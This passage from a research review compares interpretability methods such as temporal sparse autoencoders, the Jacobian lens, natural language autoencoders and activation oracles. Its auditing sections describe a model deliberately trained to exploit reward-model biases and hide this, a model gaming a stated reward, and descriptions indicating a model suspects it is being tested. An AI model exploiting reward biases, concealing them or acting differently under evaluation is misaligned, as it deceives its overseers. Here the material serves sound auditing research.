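How close together the switches must be depends on how much error we accept. Very near (3, 4), keeping the same latent causes only a tiny error, so an SAE with some tolerance needn't switch there. The proof also requires m to exceed K, which the measured rise in d doesn't establish. For example, activations that form 20 tight clusters in perpendicular directions have a d of about 20 but may hardly vary within each cluster. A typical limit of 32 to 150 latents may be enough for many neighbourhoods.

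When the limit is too tight, two activations that the model treats as nearly the same can have quite different codes. This may contribute to feature splitting. It could also partly explain why "shovel" lost latents when an adjective came before it, at least in SAEs with a hard limit.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

The method that Lubana and colleagues propose, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

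x_t ≈ D(p_t + n_t)

Both parts use the same dictionary D. To compute p_t, an attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and combines their codes, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. The method then subtracts the predictable part and applies an ordinary sparse encoder to the rest:

n_t = f(Dᵀ(x_t − Dp_t))

The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on the novel code n_t alone, so the predictable code p_t can use any number of latents. The method now assumes independence over time only for the novel part, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this assumption may be wrong.

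With the same three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and no offset b, a current activation of (2, 3) can have different novel codes in different texts. In one text, two earlier tokens have the codes (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and attention weights them equally. Then p_t is their average, (2, 1, 0), which accounts for (2, 1) of the activation. The remainder is (0, 2), so the novel code is (0, 2, 0). In another text, all the attention goes to one earlier token with the code (0, 3, 0). The remainder is (2, 0), so the novel code is (2, 0, 0).

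An ordinary SAE would give (2, 3) the same code in both texts. Here the second latent keeps the same direction but is new in one text and expected in the other. A reader of the code therefore needs to know whether an entry belongs to the novel part, which marks what this token adds, or the predictable part, which marks what the token shares with earlier ones.

The name "predictable" is slightly misleading, because the current activation helps choose which earlier codes to combine. Someone who had seen only the earlier tokens could not compute p_t.

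### Reconstruction and cost

Lubana and colleagues trained their method and ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from each model. On Gemma-2-2B, normalised error ranged from 0.139 to 0.152 across stories, web text and code for both their method and BatchTopK SAEs. Their method explained 73–79% of the variance, and the SAEs explained 72–79%. When they trained the attention layer without the sparse novel code, the error rose to between 0.34 and 0.38, so context alone can't replace that code.

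p_t has no sparsity limit, so two descriptions with equal error may not be equally simple. Luo and colleagues, who propose a rival method, calculate that the attention layer adds about a billion parameters at their dictionary size. They also found that the attention-based method reconstructed activations less accurately than their own when both had the same budget.

The predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction's length, but by itself it explained only 11–17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 64–66%. Lubana and colleagues compare the predictable part's share of the length with the 80% of variance that context explained, although length and variance are different measures. A vector that is the same for every token adds length but no variance, so some of the predictable part may be a constant, which an ordinary SAE can store in its offset b without activating any features.

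One H100 processor was enough for all the experiments. Training was sometimes unstable because the two parts compete to explain the same activation. At first the novel part explained most of the activation, and later the predictable part did. In some runs the novel part then suddenly took over again, leaving the predictable part useless. This was rare for Gemma and frequent for Llama until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. Training also worked poorly at layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through the model. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context no longer needed for choosing the next word. If so, ordinary SAEs might suit those layers better.

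### Stories, sentences, dialogue and grids

Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable codes tracked events in stories. They had GPT-5 write 50 stories with sudden changes of event and label where each event began. After they subtracted the average code, the predictable codes of tokens from the same event were much more similar than those of tokens from different events. Ordinary SAE codes and novel codes had low similarity both within and between events, and clustering the SAE codes mostly grouped repeated words, such as every "and".

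Tokens in the same event are also closer together in the text, so any slowly changing code would do fairly well on this test. A running average of ordinary SAE codes would be a useful comparison. But it would blur the boundary between two events, whereas the predictable codes formed distinct blocks that roughly matched the events. Attention can stop using earlier tokens once they are irrelevant, which may explain the sharper boundaries.

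The researchers also separated the slow and fast changes in the activations and measured how well each kind of code matched them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictable code scored 0.75 for slow changes and 0.18 for fast ones, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. The SAEs partly matched both, scoring 0.35–0.37 for slow changes and 0.54 for fast ones.

Garden-path sentences test whether codes reflect grammar. In "The old man the boat", readers usually take "the old man" as a phrase and then have to start again, because "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues report that clusters of predictable codes matched the correct reading, while clusters of SAE codes matched the misleading one. The models process text from left to right, so the activation for "man" contains nothing about "the boat". Any sign that the ambiguity has been resolved correctly must come from the codes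 of later words.

They then compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". For the predictable codes, the similarities between subject, verb and object were almost the same in both versions. For the other codes, they varied a lot. The researchers expected this stability from a code that keeps both readings open until the object appears. But a code that changes slowly would also be stable here, even if it represented nothing about grammar.

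The dialogue test used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations and a chat-trained version of Gemma, although the dictionaries were all trained on the original version. On a two-dimensional map of the codes, only the predictable codes clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's. The predictable codes also followed a much smoother path through a conversation, with a winding score of about 2, compared with 25–30 for the others. Such maps can distort distances, so a probe trained to identify the speaker would be a better test of how much information each code carries about who is speaking.

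The last test used a 500-token walk between neighbouring words on a 3 × 3 grid. The predictable codes clearly showed the grid, while the SAE codes showed only part of it. The attention layer could have strengthened the grid or created some of it, because the predictable code is a combination of earlier codes. In Arditi's simulation, averaging each word's vector with those of its neighbours was enough to produce a grid.

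Editing the model gives better evidence. Lubana and colleagues replaced the last word's position on the grid with that of another word, to see whether the model would predict the other word's neighbours. This worked for only four of the nine words with the predictable code, and for none with any other code. So the predictable code contains something that affects the model's predictions.

### Favouring codes that last

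A simpler approach is to change only how the SAE learns. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves 20% of the latents for high-level properties, such as a text being about plant biology, and uses the rest for details, such as a word being a plural noun. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level latents must also reconstruct the activation by themselves.

An extra term in the loss favours high-level codes that are similar for neighbouring tokens and different for tokens from other texts. If z_t is the high-level code of a token, z_{t−1} is that of the token before it and s is cosine similarity, the main part of this term is

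−log [exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1})) / Σ_j exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1}^{(j)}))]

where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch, including the token's own. With two texts, suppose a token's similarity is 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the neighbour from the other text. The term is then 0.37. If both similarities are 0.9, it is 0.69, so the SAE can't succeed by giving every token the same code.

On Gemma-2-2B, this SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK, and its labels were as accurate as BatchTopK's. Its high-level latents changed less from token to token than those of ordinary SAEs. Probes on its codes were better at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and only slightly worse at identifying parts of speech.

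Bhalla and colleagues found a trade-off when they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour. On Pythia-160M, accuracy at identifying which question a token came from rose by 11 percentage points, but accuracy at identifying its part of speech fell by 10.

The properties that matter for a goal don't always last. In "She saved the photo album and left the phone book", a latent for "irreplaceable" should be active on the album and inactive on the phone book a few words later. The extra term would make such a latent less likely to end up in the high-level group, though it could still be among the other 80%.

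A temporal SAE uses context only during training. Its encoder still processes one activation at a time, so identical activations always get identical codes. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which trains SAEs on chunks of text, points out that temporal SAEs still have to reconstruct each token's activation.

Luo and colleagues let context affect the code as well, but with far fewer parameters than Temporal Feature Analysis. Each latent j has a state h that combines its previous state with its current strength a:

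h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the states. Each latent has its own learned λ_j, which adds only about 16,000 parameters. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the sparsity penalty.) At λ_j = 0 the latent has no memory. At 0.9 its state halves in about 7 tokens, and at the maximum of 0.999 halving takes nearly 700.

Most latents learned short memories and a few learned long ones, although the researchers didn't choose in advance which would be long. A probe using the slowest latents identified the current subject nearly as well as one using latents that the researchers had picked using subject labels. The states aren't as sparse as the current strengths, so they give the decoder more information. But when Luo and colleagues allowed only 20 active states per token, the reconstructions were still about as good as those of ordinary SAEs.

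A state can only fade at its own fixed rate or grow when its latent is active again. If a story about a wedding suddenly turns to a fire, a slow "wedding" latent will stay active for a while. The attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis could stop representing the wedding at once.

### One code for a whole turn

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a practical problem with encoding tokens one at a time. Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the activations over each user or assistant turn and train an otherwise ordinary SAE on the averages.

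Averaging activations across tokens strengthens what the tokens have in common relative to what differs between them. Suppose a turn has 100 tokens. A shared property, such as the answer being wrong, adds the same vector of length 1 to every activation, and each token adds its own unrelated vector of length 5. In the average, the shared vector still has length 1, but the token-specific vectors mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 5/√100, or 0.5. The shared vector therefore goes from one fifth the length of the token-specific part to twice its length.

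The researchers took 1.58 million turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and averaged Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's activations over each turn. Training the SAE took about an hour and a half on four H100s. In one turn, the assistant said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the single-token SAE had latents for digits and numerical reasoning but none for mistakes.

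Der and colleagues then had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the latents' labels on 2,000 turns. It matched a list of labels to the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with labels from the ordinary SAE and 74% of the time with labels from the turn-averaged one. When asked which of the two lists described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged one about 80% of the time. The ordinary lists ranked latents by their highest strength on any token, which favours rare words that make a turn easy to recognise.

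The labelling method may explain part of the advantage in completeness. Claude based its labels for turn-averaged latents on whole turns, but based its labels for the others on texts with the active words marked. Labels based on whole turns will sound more like descriptions of a whole turn.

Averaging also hides changes within a turn. If a property has a value of 3 in the first half and −3 in the second, its average is 0. The turn-averaged SAE also cannot describe single tokens. Its error on them was 1.8 times their average squared length, so a reconstruction of all zeros would have been more accurate. Der and colleagues therefore trained a nested SAE, in which half of the latents reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token. Its error was 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, close to the errors of the SAEs specialised for each task (0.097 and 0.162).

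### Context as a separate input

All these methods take context from the surrounding text. Context could also come from a separate description, such as "for lighting a fire" or "for anchoring a boat". *Neuromodulated Constrained Autoencoders for Context-Dependent Manifold Learning* (Adriaens, Bainier and colleagues, 2026) gives an autoencoder a second input, a list of numbers that describes the context. A small network uses these numbers to set the slope and offset of each unit's activation function, while the connection weights stay the same in every context. The design imitates neuromodulation, in which chemical signals change how strongly neurons respond without rewiring them.

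They tested it on simulated physical systems. In one, a pendulum with 16 joints, the context was the lengths of four links. The method's average position error was 0.012, compared with 0.049 without the context and 0.054 when they simply added the context to the main input. Another method that used context reached 0.008, but its results varied more between training runs.

Adriaens and colleagues prove that a small change in context shifts the learned set of possible states only a little, and that the set keeps the same number of dimensions and the same basic shape. It can bend or stretch, but it can't turn from a circle into a line. This constraint suits a pendulum, which has the same joints however long its links are. It may be too strict for concepts, because a new goal might make an additional property relevant. The autoencoder also isn't a sparse dictionary, so the results don't show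 that changing slopes and offsets would work in a sparse dictionary. A comparable SAE might lower the threshold of its "floats" latent when the text mentions water.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning*, apply context even earlier, before the model has formed a representation. Their method, OAK, uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and leaves its weights unchanged. For each context, OAK learns a few extra tokens that go into the image model along with the picture. It learns them from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones, by grouping pictures of the same class and matching the groups to words. OAK can then classify a picture of a child drinking in a bedroom as "drinking" with the tokens for actions and as "residential area" with the tokens for locations.

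OAK also has to discover classes that had no labelled examples. When the context was mood, it sorted pictures from these new classes with 87.4% accuracy. It got the action, location and mood of the same picture all correct 70% of the time, compared with 43% and 52% for the two main alternatives. If mistakes in the three contexts were independent, a 70% rate would require about 89% accuracy in each.

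Wang and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of things to sell at a garage sale, one of Barsalou's goals. But the contexts they tested were actions, locations and moods, plus texture, colour, shape and count for artificial pictures. People already know these groupings, much as they know which foods are for breakfast. OAK also has to learn new tokens from examples for each new context, whereas people can start from a description of the goal.

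| Method | How context enters | What stays the same in every context | What training learns in order to use context | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Attention to earlier activations | Directions and attention layer | The attention layer | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Temporal SAE | Through the training loss only | Directions and encoder | High-level latents that change slowly | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B |
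| Persistent SAE | Each latent's own past strengths | Directions, encoder and length of memory | One number per latent | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B |
| Turn-averaged SAE | Averaging before encoding | Directions and encoder | Directions suited to averages | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Neuromodulated autoencoder | A separate list of numbers | Connection weights | A network that sets slopes and offsets | None |
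| OAK | Extra tokens in the image model's input | The image model's weights | A set of tokens for each context | None |

All four methods tested on language models use the same directions for every text. If one of them predicted people's desert-island ratings better than an ordinary SAE with the same directions, the problem would be the ordinary SAE's encoder rather than its dictionary. That conclusion would be less certain if the method used a large attention layer, because the layer might compute which objects are useful and the dictionary would only represent the result.

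## Describing activations in free text instead of a fixed vocabulary

A feature dictionary can describe an activation only as a sum of its entries. In free text, word order also matters, so "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" mean different things despite containing the same words. Free text can also describe categories that no dictionary is likely to list, such as "things to take from a burning house". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences. Most are nonsense, but the rest can name far more categories than a dictionary has entries.

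Several recent methods describe activations using single words, new phrases proposed for each text, or whole paragraphs. The freer methods can name more categories, but it is harder to tell whether their descriptions fit the activation accurately.

### One direction for each word

The most restricted of these methods is the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It reads an activation as a ranked list of tokens from the model's own vocabulary. To build it, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation h at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a matrix:

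J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model already has a matrix U that turns final-layer activations into a score for every token. Leaving out a normalisation step, the lens scores the tokens as

scores = U J h

Each token therefore has one direction, its row of UJ, and the token's score is the dot product of that direction with the activation. If "heavy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "music" has (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) scores 5 for "heavy" and 3 for "music".

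The Jacobian lens is also a fixed dictionary, but unlike an SAE's features, its directions come labeled with words. The direction for "heavy" is the one that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word "heavy" now or later.

The list can include words that the model never writes. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, these swaps worked 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

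A few words usually cover very little of an activation, never more than 10% of its variance, but variance explained can be a very poor guide to how much that part affects what the model says. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's vector into a part made of a few word directions, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Replacing the first part with another item's brought that item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

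The same direction often works in different contexts. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. After a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name an author who wrote in that language. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish, although it must have used the same information to do so.

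Averaging could also hide features whose effects depend on context. In the earlier example, a feature t made "yes" more likely for one kind of speaker and less likely for another. If the thousand prompts contained both kinds equally often, the average effect would be zero, and the lens would never read t as "yes".

Two variants followed within months. The R-lens changes the rule for tracing effects back through the layers, which improves readings from early layers. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and computes a separate matrix for each. It then combines the matrices into one, using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readings. The J++ lens was better than both earlier versions at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it applies the same matrix to every text. Keeping the matrices separate could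 have let the lens change with context.

### Phrases proposed for each text

A list of single tokens has no entry for "black hole", only separate entries for "black" and "hole". Adding the directions for those two tokens doesn't distinguish "black hole" from "hole black", because the sum is the same in either order. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes Concept Lens, which makes a new list of phrases for each activation.

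The method starts with tokens that rank high in the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. Given the original text, the model completes each token into a phrase, so "black" might become "black hole". To get a direction for each phrase, the method puts the phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember a concept and then mentions that Paris is the capital of France. It takes the activations from the sentence about Paris, subtracts their usual values and averages the differences. Since the sentence is always the same, what remains should come from the remembered phrase. The phrase's score depends on how closely its direction matches the original activation.

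Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 incomplete sentences and five models. One sentence described the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To complete it with "event horizon", the model should first represent the concept "black hole", so "black hole" is the target. The comparison method, Template Lens, used a fixed list of 38,400 concepts. The table shows averages over the five models.

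| Method | Target on the list | Target in the top 10 | Target in the top 10 if researchers add it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template Lens (fixed list) | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |
| Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |

Most of the fixed list's disadvantage came from missing entries. When the target was on its list, Template Lens put it in the top ten about 84% of the time, the same as Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens. The targets already on the list may have been easier, since Template Lens did worse when the researchers added the missing targets. A much longer list would narrow the gap, but it couldn't include every phrase.

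The new list depends heavily on the text, though. Given the text and the target's first token, the models completed the target correctly 89.9% of the time without the activation. Only the scoring step tests whether the activation contains the concept. Gong and colleagues checked this step by keeping the same candidates but replacing the activation with one from a matching sentence about another concept. The ranking shifted towards the other concept. Swapping the directions inside the model also brought the other sentence's answer into the top ten in 28–61% of trials.

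Phrases can name things that single words leave vague. In one test, the same remark appeared in a sarcastic conversation and a sincere one, and the phrase "humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the first and 4,930th in the second. A fixed list could have included this phrase, but only if someone had thought of it in advance.

### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have no list at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, modified two copies of the language model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads this text z and produces an activation R(z). Training reduces the average of

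‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstruction error is the same as in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), except that a text replaces the code. There is no sparsity penalty, but the text must be shorter than 500 tokens. The reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the text by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower error more likely.

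The loss doesn't require the text to make sense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both copies on summaries before the main training. To make the summaries, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to what it had learned at this earlier stage.

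After the warm start, NLAs typically explained 30–40% of the variance. Further training raised this to 60–80% for the three Claude models studied. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average activation. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the text's meaning, not on a code hidden in its wording.

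To check that the descriptions had something to do with the model's behaviour, the researchers edited one. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to finish the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation:

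h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. Using the difference between the two reconstructions may have worked better because subtracting them cancels any errors they share.

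Adding a vector made from a text about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two descriptions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers.

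### Finding a concept that a dictionary lacked

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with SAEs on an auditing task. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented research about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits without seeing its training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools.

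The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The researchers had trained it on general text, which didn't contain the invented research. In earlier work, an SAE trained on the target's own data helped an agent succeed, so a fixed dictionary can contain this concept. But an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model may not know which texts to include.

The NLA had also been trained only on general text, but its two halves began as copies of the target and so had already learned the invented research. The verbaliser might therefore have decoded "reward-model bias" from the activation, or it might have decoded something vaguer and filled in the rest from what it had already learned. Either would be useful to an auditor, but this ambiguity makes the result weaker evidence about what a single activation contains.

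### How often the text is false

NLAs often produce false claims about the text, which researchers call confabulation. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the NLA's description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names and details, and that most false claims were related to the text.

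Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They had another language model split each description into claims and check them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. The descriptions were still informative, since a model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

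One example suggests how both can be true. In the source text, a singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description included the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader can still tell from them that the text is about someone's real name, and two of them sound a little like Grizzell.

The 76–93% figure probably overstates how often NLAs are wrong about the activation. The check counts a claim as unsupported if the source text doesn't state or imply it. When an NLA mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word, that claim might have failed the check even though it was right about what the model would do.

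Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Their measure of confabulation and writing defects had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with variance explained. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly, so these correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes more confabulation.

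Changing the reward is a better test. Lek and colleagues point out that squared error doesn't capture some of the information in a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the average of the first two is still (0, 0), so the reconstructor's expected error doesn't fall. Their method, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help to remove it. If the noisy version is (0.5, 0.5), it is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the description "horizontal" shows that (1, 0) is the right one of the two.

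With this reward, 61–73% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78–84% for ordinary NLAs on the same models, and the descriptions were about as useful. So some of the confabulation depends on the reward.

Several checks help to sort the claims:

- Anyone with the source text can check claims about it directly.
- Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.
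- Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases.
- Other methods can test a hypothesis that an NLA suggests. When Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for a cause and found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

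### The activation or a plausible context

The first three checks only test claims about the source text. Understanding what the model is doing with the text requires claims about the activation, and nobody has a list of true claims to check those against.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't test such claims. They imagine a description with two claims, that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, replacing the second with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would leave the score much the same. A text can therefore score well by leading the reconstructor to the right place in activation space, even if it is wrong about what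 the model is doing there.

They read the deletion test in the same way. Deleting a false claim related to the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. We would expect this if the score tracks closeness, whereas relatedness shouldn't matter for false claims if it tracks truth. Lek and colleagues also cite evidence that NLAs with different warm starts can reconstruct activations about equally well even though their descriptions differ in plausibility.

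The reconstructor's design strengthens their argument. Its prompt presents the description as a text to summarise, and its output comes from the same layer as the original activation. A made-up passage should therefore score well if reading it produces nearly the same activation as reading the real one. For example, the description of the carrot couplet included "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick", which isn't in the poem but is a plausible line from a similar one. Many confabulations make more sense as parts of a plausible context than as statements about the activation.

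The editing experiments are the best reply, because they test what the model does. Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal link, but not that the link is the one described. Steering from "reward" to "penalty" might change what the model believes about its situation, or it might act like an extra instruction in the prompt. The same doubt applies to descriptions in which the model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic found such descriptions on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These descriptions also tended to become rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. A model that only detected a prompt's artificial style would produce the same pattern.

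This argument shows that a description can be false even when the reconstruction is good, but it doesn't show that descriptions are usually false. SAE labels have a similar weakness, since a label can predict when a latent is active without identifying what the model uses the latent for. But an SAE computes its code from the activation with a simple calculation, while a verbaliser is a full language model that can add its own inferences.

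### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA's description contains whatever helps to rebuild the activation, so it may omit the property a researcher cares about. Activation oracles, named by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, are language models that instead take an activation and a specific question, such as "What language is this text in?", and answer it.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which researchers usually get by controlling the text. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks the model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The activation comes from later in the conversation, and the question is how the assistant engages the user. The researchers know the answer should mention paradoxes because of the earlier request. They can't write such questions for a property they don't know how to put into a text, or for a concept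 they haven't thought of, so the oracle has to generalise from a narrow set of questions.

Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles answer better if they first learn to reproduce the text that led to an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to 10%. The oracles also made up answers. For example, when asked why a model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated story about memorable brand names. An oracle can build a plausible answer around the question, so its fabrications are harder to spot than an NLA's.

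### Categories that change with a goal

None of these studies tests whether descriptions of the same objects change with a goal the way people's judgements do. The closest is an experiment with the Jacobian lens that kept the passage the same and changed the question before it. When the question was what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared among the top words at three places in the passage. When the task was just to predict the next word, "adjective" didn't appear, although the model correctly predicted an adjective. The goal changed which labels the lens showed, but the model used the information both times. So even if a description of "basketball" doesn't mention floating, the model may still be using that information.

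Free text would make a goal easy to state. Researchers could ask an oracle whether an object would be a good anchor for a boat, or put the goal in the text and see what an NLA writes about a safe and a wooden chair. But a correct answer would be weak evidence about what the model being studied represents, because an oracle that decodes only "safe" from the activation can infer that safes are heavy and sink. Its answers would then agree with people's desert-island ratings even if the model being studied had never represented usefulness. The dictionary test avoided this problem by using a readout much simpler than a language model.

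The model's mistakes would be more informative. If a model wrongly chooses the chair as an anchor, a description of its activation should present the chair as a good anchor, while a reader relying on its own knowledge would prefer the safe. Researchers could also change "good anchor" to "bad anchor" in the description, steer the model with the difference, and check whether it changes its choice of object for anchoring a boat but not for lighting a fire.

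## What each method can be relied on for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that SAEs are good at finding concepts nobody had thought of, while simpler methods usually do better at detecting or steering a concept someone can name beforehand. They think this difference explains why some researchers find SAEs disappointing and others find them useful. For example, an SAE could help an auditor who notices a model putting chocolate in recipes but has no concept to test for yet, whereas a researcher who asks whether a model treats a wooden chair as a good anchor already has a concept in mind and would usually do better with a simpler method. They kept the argument in the 2026 version but cut the words "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the title.

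### Finding a concept nobody had in mind

Peng and colleagues support their argument mainly with two studies. In one, Rajiv Movva and colleagues looked for what makes readers engage with news headlines. They trained an SAE on vectors that each represent a whole headline, picked out latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. One latent was active on both "Sometimes Silence Is The Best Form Of Protest" and "Why are People In Mexico Taking To The Streets?", although only the first contains the word "protest". Nobody had to suggest protest as a topic in advance. In the other study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues used a method closely related to the SAE to list what a language model represents while it adds numbers or plans the next line of a poem.

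The headline and poem studies require different things from a dictionary. For headlines, a latent is useful if people can recognise what its headlines have in common and if it still predicts engagement on new ones, whether or not the model that produced the vectors has a feature for protest. The poem study makes a claim about the model itself, so its latents have to match something the model uses. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs found almost only the most frequent features. This is therefore a bigger problem for discoveries about the model itself, particularly in auditing, where people are often looking for something rare.

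A dictionary may also lack a feature for the concept a researcher is trying to discover. In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent had to find a cause it hadn't been told about, which is a discovery task by Peng and colleagues' definition. The SAE had no latent for reward-model bias, and free-text descriptions helped much more than the SAE did. So SAEs suit discovery only if the concept was common enough in their training data to get a latent.

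Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and reached a similar view to Peng and colleagues. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team credits SAEs with some surprising findings, such as that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. But when there is a clear target, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead of using SAEs. It reduced its work on SAEs because they didn't seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

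### Detecting a concept someone can name

The largest comparisons of detectors were unfavorable to SAEs. As Peng and colleagues recount, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations and another on the SAE codes for the same activations. The codes gave no advantage, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where a short code might have helped most.

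Wu and Arora (2025) introduced AxBench, a benchmark for detection and steering. For the detection test, a language model wrote texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods beat the SAE on Gemma-2-2B. One was an ordinary classifier on the activations, and another was asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. Asking is the most flexible free-text method, but the language model reads only the text, so it can't detect something that the model being studied represents but the text doesn't show.

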